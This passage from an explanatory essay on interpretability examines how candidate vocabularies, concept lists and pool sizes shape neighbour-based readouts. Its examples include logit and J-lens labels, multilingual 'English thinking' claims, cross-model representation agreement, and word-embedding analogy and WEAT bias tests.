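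The low scores therefore came largely from the comparison rather than the models. The update gives corrected results only for the three models with the largest drops, and the 68% average appears to be based on the original scores. In these models, the hubs lowered the acceptance rate because their words didn't fit the pictures, but a hub such as "background" might have raised it.

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, rebuilt LatentLens for four models, three of which were not in the original study. The replication is not fully independent, since Krojer worked on both papers and the captions and judging method were the same. They found that a small fraction of the nearest neighbours, mostly in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, were whitespace tokens, which had high cosine similarity but no meaning. They searched 32 neighbours and kept the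 first five non-blank words. This makes the lists readable but hides that the best match for some patches was blank.

Feucht and colleagues made the replication to test a method of their own, the verbalization lens. They first identified the attention heads that a model uses to read printed text in a picture. They then combined the weights of those heads into one matrix,

L = Σ W_O W_V,

where W_V and W_O are the matrices through which a head reads a vector and writes its output. Applying the logit lens to Lh instead of h shows what these heads would write if they all attended to the vector h.

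The candidates for this lens are the ordinary output vocabulary. Even so, Feucht and colleagues found that it performed about as well as LatentLens on three models and beat it by 40.5 percentage points on LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Hubs may explain part of the 40.5-point gap, since the LatentLens comparison used cosine similarity and LLaVA-NeXT-34B was one of the three models that later needed correcting.

The result weakens the case that the logit lens did poorly on image patches because of its vocabulary. The vocabulary contained suitable words, but the patch vectors had to pass through the right matrix first. Not every learned map helps much, since on Llama 3 with SigLIP, the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's output, scored 8.9%, compared with 7.1% for the plain logit lens and 62.3% for LatentLens.

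### Concepts longer than a token

Limiting candidates to single tokens is a more serious problem when it takes a phrase to name the concept. In the prompt about gravity and light, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. A reader who saw only that token could not tell whether it referred to a black hole or black coffee. Adding or averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" is a poor fix because it ignores word order, so "hole black" gives the same result.

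Gong and colleagues developed Concept Lens, which builds new candidates for each query:

1. It selects tokens from the J-lens list as possible first words, and has the model complete them with the original prompt in view.
2. It places each completed phrase C in a fixed text that asks the model to remember a concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris.
3. It collects the model's vectors h_t(C) at chosen positions in the sentence about Paris, subtracts the usual vector μ_t at each position, and takes a weighted average.
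4. It compares the direction of this average with the query, after mapping both towards the final layer, and ranks the phrase alongside the vocabulary tokens.

The third step gives the phrase the vector

v_C = Σ_t α_t (h_t(C) − μ_t),

with weights α_t that sum to 1. The surrounding text is the same for every phrase, so what remains after the subtraction should come mostly from the phrase itself.

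To test these vectors, the researchers took 500 words that are single tokens in all five models and split each into two pieces, such as "air" and "port". The vector built from the two pieces was closest to the original word's J-lens direction 98.0% to 99.8% of the time. Using the first piece alone or averaging the two pieces succeeded at most 66.8% of the time.

Concept Lens put the right concept in the top ten for 23.1–46.5% of the 2,400 prompts with the J-lens, and for 40.3–61.9% with the R-lens, a variant designed to work better at early layers. Missing candidates were again a major reason for failure. Adding the right concept to the pool raised the J-lens range to 80.2–98.8% and the R-lens range to 81.8–95.9%.

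Building the pool from the prompt creates another risk, because a model that has just read about gravity and trapped light may propose "black hole" regardless of what the query vector contains. Gong and colleagues checked for this by keeping the candidates fixed and replacing the query with a vector from a paired prompt about another concept. The ranking moved towards the other concept, so it depended on the vector.

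They also intervened in the model by removing one concept's direction and adding the other's. In 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, depending on the model and lens, the paired answer entered the top ten and the original answer dropped out. Random directions of matched size had this effect in at most 1.6% of trials. They acknowledge that the model may not represent the expected concept on every prompt, so some of the readout's apparent failures may be correct readings.

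Longer labels can express distinctions that no single token could. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two puzzles, although one of them contradicted itself. Concept Lens gave "contradiction between the statements" for that one and "youngest person" for the other. The token lists were still useful clues. Given the right first token and the original prompt, the models completed the intended concept 89.9% of the time. A person reading the token list has to make the same guess without knowing whether the first token is right.

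### Which language the labels come from

Vocabularies also cover languages unevenly. A common English word usually has its own token, while its Russian translation may be split into several. This matters for the claim that multilingual models think in English.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. In one prompt, the task was to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. On such prompts, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's overtook it only near the end. The pattern held in all three sizes of Llama 2, for both translation and filling a gap in a sentence.

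The logit lens spread its probability over the whole vocabulary, but the main results covered only the correct word in each of the two languages, so they would not have shown a rise in a third language. The researchers also chose Chinese words that were single tokens, whereas only 55% of their French words, 43% of their German words and 13% of their Russian words were single tokens.

This difference seems to have affected the results. When the task was only to repeat a word, Chinese rose alongside English or faster, while in the other languages English still came first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker where a language has its own tokens. If a Russian word has no row in the output table, the lens has no whole-word candidate to compare with the English one. Missing tokens can't explain the Chinese translation results, though, because both the Chinese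 and the English words were available as candidates.

Wendler and colleagues think that Llama 2's middle layers work with abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, but they don't conclude that the model translates everything into English. They also measured how closely the internal vectors aligned with the output table, on a scale where a typical token scores 100%. In the largest model, the vectors scored only about 20% until layer 70 of 80, so much of what they contained could not be read with the logit lens.

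Later studies widened the set of possible answers. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) took the top token from the whole vocabulary while models continued ordinary sentences. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) added up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) varied the list of candidate languages and found that this made comparatively little difference for a given model and method. Models differed much more in how the estimated language changed from layer to layer.

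A stronger challenge concerns lenses that have to be fitted to a collection of texts. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted one J-lens on English texts and another on Chinese texts, then gave both the same vector, taken from layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B as the model read a Chinese prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom. The English lens returned "London" and the Chinese lens returned "伦敦", the city's Chinese name.

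Changing the fitting texts moves the J-lens's candidate vectors while the query and the labels stay the same. On Ministral-3-8B, lenses fitted on English and Chinese texts had different top tokens for 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1% to 10%. On Qwen3.5-9B, English and German lenses also disagreed often, so the effect doesn't require two scripts. These two lenses disagreed about as often when the number of fitting texts was tripled.

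He and colleagues then looked for what the two answers had in common. They split each token's row in the output table, w_v, into a few components that many tokens share:

w_v = μ + Σᵢ z_vi dᵢ + r_v.

Here μ is the average row, dᵢ is the direction of a shared component, z_vi is how much of that component token v's row contains, and r_v is the remainder. If x is the vector that the lens passes to the output table, component i contributes z_vi (x · dᵢ) to the token's score. "London" and "伦敦" have different rows, but the same component contributed most to both scores.

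When the English and Chinese lenses disagreed about the top token, the largest component was still the same in 44% of cases on Qwen and 60% to 61% on Ministral. Changing the fitting texts therefore changed the language of the answer much more than its subject.

The language of the top token can't by itself show which language, if any, the model is working in. This weakens the argument in Anthropic's J-lens paper that English words on the list for a Chinese prompt are evidence of processing in English. It doesn't directly affect the Llama 2 results, because the logit lens needs no fitting texts.

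*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) supports an early preference for English with evidence that doesn't depend on labelling the internal vectors. It compares the logit lens with activation patching, in which researchers copy a vector from one run of a model into another and observe how the output changes. Both methods suggest that the middle layers default to English and other widely used Latin-script languages.

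In the test from English to Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the probability of English function words rose from 1.2% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. Tokens in Latin script had about half of the probability up to layer 15, but this may only reflect their share of the vocabulary, so the later rise is more informative than the starting level.

Feucht and colleagues report that their verbalization lens often returns Chinese words for Qwen3-VL models, which were trained on more Chinese. The language of the label can affect which distinctions a readout makes. In an image with a mobile phone and a landline, the English token "phone" scored highly on both, while the Chinese word "手机" scored highly only on the mobile and "电话" only on the landline.

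### Concept lists and probe datasets

Researchers who name individual neurons face the same problem with both their list of possible names and their probe dataset, which is the collection of images or texts on which they observe the neuron.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) automates the naming of neurons in image models. The method records how strongly a neuron responds to each image in a probe dataset, and uses CLIP to score how well each concept on a list fits each image. It then names the neuron after the concept whose scores best match those responses. It always picks a name from the list, even when none fits the neuron well. A longer list won't help if the probe images don't include what the neuron responds to most.

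In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) used a pool of image descriptions written by ChatGPT to explain CLIP's attention heads. For each head, they chose the descriptions that together accounted for as much of the variation in its output as possible. Many heads seemed to specialise in a property such as shape, colour or location. A different pool could yield different descriptions for the same outputs.

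The best-known warning about probe datasets is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which examined the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT. Within one dataset, these sentences often seemed to share a simple theme, but in another dataset the same neuron could appear to have a different theme. The paper attributes this partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to common text collections covering only narrow slices of possible English sentences. It recommends testing any interpretation on several datasets.

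The captions in LatentLens serve as both the candidate list and the probe dataset, since they supply both the words and the vectors. Krojer and colleagues expect less meaningful results for subjects that Visual Genome covers poorly, such as specialised scientific images and non-Western settings. The texts used to fit a J-lens resemble a probe dataset, and the disagreement between the English and Chinese lenses is a recent example of the problem seen in BERT.

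Lengthening the candidate list may not add enough of the missing names. Gong and colleagues gave Template Lens 38,400 concepts, three times as many as in its 12,800-concept version, but the list still lacked about three quarters of the concepts that the prompts required.

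## How the number of candidates changes what counts as near

Adding candidates can raise the best score on a neighbour list but never lower it, because all the old candidates are still available. Part of any increase is due to chance, since a larger pool offers more opportunities for an accidental match. The rest comes from new candidates that really fit better.

### The best match among random directions

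Take a query vector and a candidate that points in a random direction in d dimensions. Their cosine is zero on average. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives its standard deviation, 1/√d, which is about 0.036 for 768 dimensions. When d is large, the cosine is close to normally distributed, so it exceeds t standard deviations with a probability of very roughly e^(−t²/2). Among n candidates, we would expect about n · e^(−t²/2) above that level. This number falls to one at t = √(2 ln n), so the best of n random candidates has a cosine of roughly

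√(2 ln n) · (1/√d) = √((2 ln n) / d).

| Candidates | Dimensions | Best cosine by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4,096 | 0.07 |
| 3 million | 4,096 | 0.085 |
| 50,000 | 768 | 0.17 |

At these sizes the formula gives values up to a tenth too high. Sixty times as many candidates raise the best chance score only slightly, because n is inside a logarithm, but moving from 4,096 to 768 dimensions more than doubles it.

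Searching a whole table for its closest pair compares more pairs than looking up one query, so a high cosine is more likely to turn up by chance. In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) calculate how high that cosine should be for n unrelated vectors in d dimensions. When d is large, the highest cosine among all n²/2 pairs is about 2√(ln n / d), or 0.10 for 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Chance scores are much higher in fewer dimensions. Among 50 unrelated vectors in 30 dimensions, they calculate that the closest pair can have a cosine as high as 0.615.

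All these figures assume that vectors are spread evenly across directions, which is rarely true in language models. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives the same 1/√d scale, but only for vectors without a dominant mean. With a dominant mean like GPT-J's, two random tokens have a cosine of about 0.74, ten times the table's figure for the nearest of 50,000 candidates.

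Subtracting the mean is not enough if a few directions hold most of the remaining variance. Queries and candidates then differ mainly along those few directions, and the d in the formula should be an effective dimension instead of the number of coordinates. A common measure is the participation ratio,

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. It equals d if all directions have the same variance and approaches 1 as one of them takes over. If 100 equally strong directions held all the variance in a 4,096-dimensional space, the best of 50,000 random candidates would have a cosine of about 0.4. In the GPT-2 sentence vectors that Parupudi measured, one coordinate held 41% of the variance, which puts the effective dimension below 6. The formula then gives a value above 1, which no cosine can reach, so only a null distribution measured on the model's own vectors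 can supply the baseline.

Candidates also resemble one another. A word's singular, plural and capitalised forms may lie so close together that they count as little more than one random draw, which slightly lowers the highest score expected by chance for a truly random query. But queries usually come from the same model as the candidates and tend to lie where the candidates are crowded, so in practice the scores are higher. If one form of a word gets onto the list by accident, the others probably will too, and the list will seem to have a theme.

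### Comparing neighbour lists across models

Some of the best measurements of the effect of pool size come from a debate over whether different models represent the world in the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

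A vision model and a language model have different coordinates, so there is no direct way to take a cosine between their vectors. Huh and colleagues compared neighbour lists instead. Suppose we have n images, each with a caption. For item i, let A_k(i) be the k items whose images are nearest in the vision model, and B_k(i) the k items whose captions are nearest in the language model. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour agreement is the average share of entries that the two lists have in common:

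s = (1/n) Σᵢ |A_k(i) ∩ B_k(i)| / k.

An item whose two lists of ten share three entries contributes 0.3. If the models are unrelated, each entry on one list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other, so the agreement expected by chance is about k/n. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and 1,024 items from Wikipedia, which gives a chance agreement of just under 0.01. The agreement they measured was well above that and was higher for stronger language models.

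Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the same 1,024 items as queries but let the models choose neighbours from much larger pools. These are their results for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B:

| Pool | Agreement, k = 10 | Agreement, k = 1 | Chance, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 items | 0.135 | 0.058 | 0.0098 |
| 15 million items | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.0000007 |

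Agreement fell sharply even though the neighbours got closer. When the pool grew from 1,024 candidates to a million, the average cosine with the nearest neighbour rose from 0.799 to 0.906 in the vision model and from 0.502 to 0.757 in the language model. For random directions, the formula above predicts increases of only about 0.06 and 0.03. Most of the increase therefore probably came from better matches, but these differed between the two models.

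### Agreement for lack of alternatives

Koepke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a picture of a car. If a small pool contains only one other car, both models are likely to choose it, because no other candidate is as similar. In a pool of a million, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, and the language model can find a caption that names the same model of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they no longer match. The models already differed in this way, but the small pool had no candidates that could reveal it.

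A fixed k measures finer structure as the pool grows. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the nearest 1%, while ten out of 15 million are the nearest 0.00007%. When Koepke and colleagues always took the nearest 1%, agreement stayed stable as the pool grew. With a million items, the advantage of stronger language models vanished at k = 10 but returned when k was 1% of the pool.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain this using a boundary around each query at the distance of its k-th neighbour. The two models' lists differ when an item is inside the boundary in one model and outside it in the other. They prove that, for independently drawn items, the expected share of replaced neighbours is approximately the expected number of these crossings divided by k. With a larger pool, the boundary is closer to the query. Many candidates then lie at almost the same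 distance from the query, so a small difference between the models is enough to move one across the boundary.

They measured the effect on up to 16,384 images from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. With k = 10, agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.091 in a pool of 256 to 0.0085 in the largest pool. Each doubling of the pool typically reduced agreement between these pairs by about a third. The reduction was about 14% for pairs of vision models and less than 1% for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. Chance agreement halves with each doubling. At the same ratio of k to the pool size n, the typical scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other, so that ratio is a reasonable basis for comparing pools of different sizes.

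The stable pairs show that a larger pool doesn't necessarily lower agreement. Koepke and colleagues found the same in pools of up to a million candidates, where two sizes of OpenLLaMA chose the same nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of queries, whatever the pool size. Replacing the original captions with detailed ones of around 500 words raised the agreement between vision and language models, but it still declined as the pool grew.

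Agreement of 0.008 among 15 million items is about 12,000 times the chance level, whereas agreement of 0.135 among 1,024 items is only 14 times. Koepke and colleagues argue that an overlap of 1% is still not convergence, however far above chance it is, because identical representations would agree at every scale. This seems right. The multiple may also overstate how similar the models' representations are, because most of the remaining matches that Koepke and colleagues inspected in the large pools were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

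Near-duplicates can also lower agreement if only one side of the comparison has them. In another experiment, Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with up to twelve generated images for each caption. An image's nearest neighbours were then often other images of the same caption, while the caption's neighbours had to be captions of something else. Agreement fell as they added images, even at k = n/100. A readout that stores many vectors per word has a similar problem, because vectors for one word can fill the whole list of neighbours.

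Coarse matches may also explain why LatentLens's acceptance rate fell so little when Krojer and colleagues kept just 1% of its captions. If a smaller pool returns "clock" for a wristwatch, a lenient judge may still accept it.

### What shuffling corrects

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines a different weakness in the evidence, which affects centred kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers often compare models with CKA as well as with neighbour lists. CKA uses the similarities between all pairs of items at once. It is above zero even for unrelated representations, and this baseline rises as the vectors gain dimensions relative to the number of items. By contrast, the chance level of mutual nearest-neighbour agreement depends only on the number of neighbours counted (k) and the number of items (n).

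Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. This is the same problem as picking the best of n random candidates. With M pairs of layers, the highest score expected by chance can grow in proportion to √(ln M), so deeper models may look more alike just because they have more layers to compare.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

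1. Compute the score s with every image paired with its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions among the images and compute the score again. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores and take the one at the 95th percentile as the threshold c.
4. Report max((s − c) / (s_max − c), 0), where s_max is the highest possible score.

If s is the best score over all pairs of layers, each shuffle must repeat the search over all pairs, using the same new order of captions at every layer. The threshold is then also a maximum over layers.

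Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest-neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are near one another, but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

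In their reply, Koepke and colleagues question whether this agreement is local. Gröger and colleagues also used 1,024 items and k = 10, so their neighbourhoods covered the nearest 1% of items, which reflects the coarse structure that survives in pools of any size. Calibration can't detect this because shuffling breaks every connection between images and captions, including the broad ones. A score above the threshold may therefore only mean that both models can tell cars from churches. Subtracting the chance level also changes agreement by at most about 0.009 for 1,024 items, and by less than 0.0001 for 100,000 or more. The finding of above-chance agreement still stands, but the reply weakens the claim that the agreement is local.

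The loss of the CKA trend is also in doubt. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold for the best pair of layers closely follows the pair with the highest chance score, which need not be the pair with the best real match. If that chance score grows faster with model size than the real score, calibration can reverse the trend. This happened in the LLaMA-1 family, where the rank correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration, though the family had only three sizes. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families they tested.

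Neighbour agreement is itself sensitive to outlier dimensions. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling the vectors to length 1. When Shi and colleagues scaled without clipping on the middle layers of the BLOOMZ language models, the correlation between neighbour agreement and model size went from 0.84 to −0.92, so larger models now had lower agreement with the vision models.

### The same neighbours at different distances

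CKA and neighbour lists differ in two ways. CKA covers the whole data set and compares amounts of similarity, while neighbour lists cover small regions and record only which items are near. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences. To cover the whole data set without comparing distances, it counts how many links two models' minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length.

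After calibration, this overlap between minimum spanning trees also rose with model ability, and its rank correlation with neighbour agreement was 0.968 across 204 pairs of models. You et al. concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. However, a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi et al. found that such links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, so the tree overlap mostly repeats the neighbour agreement at k = 1. You et al. also used only 1,024 items, so their study doesn't show whether the shared links would remain in a denser pool.

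Their result on distances is more useful for reading neighbour lists. They gave each shared neighbour a weight of

exp(−|ln D_A − ln D_B| / τ),

where D_A and D_B are its distances from the query in the two models, after putting both models on a common scale. A small τ demands close agreement. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in distance reduces the weight to 0.39, and at τ = 0.01 it reduces it almost to zero. Neighbour agreement fell to 39% of its original value at τ = 0.1 and to 6% at τ = 0.01.

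Some fall is unavoidable, since the weights can only lower the score. The advantage of more capable models also faded as τ shrank, which is more informative. Two models can therefore have the same neighbours at quite different distances, and a similarity cut-off that works for one model may be wrong for another.

### Hard and easy alternatives

Agreement can stay high even when the pairs are wrong. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) replaced every COCO image's caption with the caption of a similar image. Two people independently checked a sample of the new captions. After weighting the sample to represent the whole set, the researchers estimated that both annotators would call 61% of the new captions wrong.

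They then tested 22 models trained to match images with text. For each measure, they calculated how much of the original score's margin over a random pairing remained with the similar captions.

| Measure | Share of the margin that remained |
|---|---|
| Neighbour agreement, k = 50 | about three quarters |
| Assigned caption or image in the top ten | about half |
| Assigned caption or image ranked first | about a tenth |

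If two skiing photographs exchange captions, each still has a caption about skiing, with other skiing captions nearby, so the neighbour lists hardly change even though the captions' details may now be wrong. Weng and colleagues attribute the differences in the table to scale, because agreement at k = 50 is measured over many neighbours while first place depends on the closest alternatives. But scale can't be the whole explanation, because when they reduced k to ten, neighbour agreement still kept more of its margin than the top-ten test in all 22 models.

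They recommend testing claims of alignment against similar but wrong captions. A random shuffle is a much weaker test because most of its captions are obviously wrong. They also recommend stating the scale of any measure along with its value.

The same weakness affects any pool in which most of the alternatives are easy to rule out. Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues (2026), in *Many Brains, One Geometry*, trained a system to identify the picture or video a person was viewing from a brain scan. The candidates came from seven datasets. The right one was in the system's top ten between 0.3% and 38.1% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.08% by chance. But they caution that a system could beat chance just by recognising which dataset a scan came from, since this rules out most of the candidates. When they restricted the pool to the right dataset, accuracy generally rose, but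 the chance level rose too because there were fewer candidates.

A model's vocabulary is a similar mixture of English words, Chinese characters and pieces of program code. A vector that encodes only "this is code" could place code tokens at the top of the list and easily beat a baseline computed over the whole vocabulary. Testing whether it also encodes a particular command would require comparing that command's score with those of other code tokens.

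## How word lists drive analogy and bias tests on word embeddings

Researchers ran into the candidate-set problem with word embeddings, years before anyone projected a language model's internal vectors onto its vocabulary. Word embeddings give each word a single vector, regardless of the sentence it appears in. Programs such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText learn these vectors from large collections of text, and words that occur in similar contexts end up close together. Two kinds of test became popular, analogies, which were meant to show that the vectors capture relations between words, and association tests, which were meant to measure social bias. Both compare cosine similarities, and both depend heavily on which words the researcher allows or supplies.

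### Analogies and the forbidden answers

The standard example is "man is to woman as king is to X". The usual method takes the vector for "king", adds the offset from "man" to "woman", and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. In general, for a pair a and a* and a starting word b, it looks for the x that maximises

cos(x, b + a* − a).

The expected answer, here "queen", is b*. The formula adds both a* and b, so swapping them to get "man is to king as woman is to X" doesn't change the query.

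The original word2vec program, the gensim library and most research code apply a rule that the formula omits. They remove a, a* and b from the candidates before looking for the nearest word. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested the method without this rule on a standard set of almost 20,000 analogies in 14 categories. The nearest word was b, the word the method starts from, in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. "Queen" can typically come first only because the code has removed "king".

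*Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) found a similar problem in a widely used embedding of Google News articles. The method answered 74% of the same analogies correctly with the rule and only 21% without it.

A little geometry shows why b is so hard to beat. Suppose that b has length 1 and that b* is b plus an offset of length r at right angles to it. Let a* − a also have length r and be at right angles to b, and let c be the cosine between the two offsets. Then b* beats b only if

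c > (√(1 + r²) − 1) / r².

The right-hand side is close to 0.5 when the offsets are short, and 0.41 when they are as long as b. In a space of 300 dimensions, unrelated directions rarely have a cosine above 0.15, so two offsets with a cosine of 0.3 would be clearly related, but the method would still return b. Its failure without the rule therefore doesn't show that the offsets are unrelated.

Because the rule removes the noun itself from the candidates, the method can find the correct plural even when the offset doesn't capture the plural relation. A noun's nearest neighbour is often its plural, so almost any small step from the noun will lead there. Linzen found that returning the noun's nearest neighbour, with no offset, gave the correct plural 70% of the time. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which moves in the wrong direction, still gave the correct plural 45% of the time.

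Across all 14 categories, the full method scored 60% in that embedding, while choosing the nearest neighbour of b scored about 24%. The offset does contribute, but the accuracy figure overstates how much. When Linzen reversed each question, which only reverses the offset, the score for common capital cities fell from 90% to 53%, because countries and capitals have different neighbours.

### "Man is to doctor"

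The exclusion rule does more harm when one of the input words would be a reasonable answer. Researchers and journalists have often cited "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as proof that embeddings contain gender stereotypes. An unbiased embedding should presumably give "doctor", but the standard code cannot return it. Nissim and colleagues ran three well-known queries with and without the rule.

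| Query | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to X | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to X | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to X | homemaker | computer programmer |

The last column doesn't show that the embedding is unbiased. Without the rule, the method also returns "king" for the female counterpart of a king, so we would expect it to return "doctor" whether or not the vectors contain a stereotype. Nissim and colleagues accept, based on evidence from other methods, that embeddings contain human biases, but conclude that analogies are a poor way to detect them.

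The answer "gynecologist" is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect who the doctors are or who their patients are. Replacing "woman" with "dog" in the analogy gave "veterinarian".

The size of the vocabulary matters too. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used a different method. They searched for pairs of words whose vectors differ in the same direction as those of "man" and "woman", and required the two words in a pair to lie within a distance δ of each other. They set δ to 1 and kept only the 50,000 most frequent words. Nissim and colleagues fixed "doctor" as one word of the pair and varied both δ and the vocabulary size.

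| Vocabulary | δ = 0.8 | δ = 1.0 | δ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 words | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 words | doctors | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 words | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |

"Gynecologist" was the 51,839th most frequent word, so the original cut-off narrowly excluded it. Someone could produce or avoid a stereotype with the same vectors by changing this cut-off, a setting that few readers would notice.

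People's expectations also influence which results get reported. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark which analogies were stereotypes, and the instructions gave "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as an example of a stereotype. The workers' judgement of that analogy is therefore not independent evidence.

Nissim and colleagues describe a more serious case in a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues, which reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" as evidence of racial bias. Manzini and colleagues had accidentally reversed the query, and their actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". A later version of the paper corrected the mistake and used new examples. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce these, one of the reported words ranked 7,172nd on average among the possible answers.

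### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, avoids the search for a single nearest word. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into categories. People are faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do. WEAT replaces reaction times with cosine similarities, and replaces the search through a vocabulary with four lists of words:

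- two target lists, X and Y, such as flowers and insects
- two attribute lists, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

The association of a target word w is its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with those in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b).

The effect size compares the associations of the two target lists:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y).

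A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce the difference. It pools the target words and repeatedly splits them into two lists of the original size. The p-value is the share of splits that produce a larger difference than the real one.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied this to a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The effect size was 1.50 for flowers being more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were, and 1.41 for the same comparison between European American and African American names. It was 1.81 for men's names being associated with careers and women's names with family. Psychologists conventionally consider an effect size above 0.8 large.

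### What the effect size leaves out

An invented example shows why a large effect size need not mean a strong association. Suppose the two words in X have associations of 0.012 and 0.010, and the two words in Y have associations of 0.002 and 0.004. The means are 0.011 and 0.003, so the difference is 0.008. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.0048, and

d = 0.008 / 0.0048 ≈ 1.7.

(This divides the squared deviations by n − 1, as Caliskan's code does according to May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*. Dividing by n would give 1.9.)

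Multiplying all four associations by 50 gives 0.6 and 0.5 against 0.1 and 0.2. The difference and the standard deviation both become 50 times as large, so d is still about 1.7, even though the target words hardly distinguished between A and B before and now do so strongly. The effect size measures how cleanly the two target lists separate, regardless of the size of the associations. In an anisotropic embedding, where all cosines are close together, tiny differences can therefore still give a large d.

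The effect size also doesn't show whether a group's words are closer to A or to B. If we subtract 0.007 from all four original values, X has associations of 0.005 and 0.003, and Y has −0.005 and −0.003. The effect size stays the same, but the words in Y are now closer to B, whereas every word was originally closer to A. A test of names and pleasantness could therefore give the same result whether one group's names were unpleasant or only less pleasant than the other's.

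The largest possible d also depends on the length of the target lists. With two words in each list, d cannot exceed 1.73, so our example is almost at the maximum. The limit is 1.94 for lists of eight words and approaches 2 as the lists get longer.

The permutation test offers some protection against reading too much into short lists. Four words can be split into two labelled pairs in only six ways, so even the most extreme split has a p-value of 1/6 if we count the real split. But May and colleagues report that the original code fitted a normal curve to 100,000 random splits and took the p-value from its tail, which can give far smaller values than counting splits allows. They found that their own data, from models that encode whole sentences, did not always fit a normal curve, and they counted splits instead.

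Caliskan-Islam and colleagues say that the cosines have no intuitive meaning. They also say that their p-values and effect sizes don't mean what they would in a psychological experiment, because the "subjects" are words, not people. Their argument requires only that the associations run in the same direction as human biases. Others go wrong when they read the effect size, d, as an amount of bias and use it to compare models.

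### Attribute words that reverse the result

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) considers target lists of one word each. The standard deviation (dividing by n) is then always half the difference between the two words' associations, so the effect size is always 2 or −2. A difference in association of 0.001 between "dog" and "cat" gave the maximum effect size.

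They also showed that the choice of attribute words can reverse the result. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had the maximum effect size and a p-value of zero.

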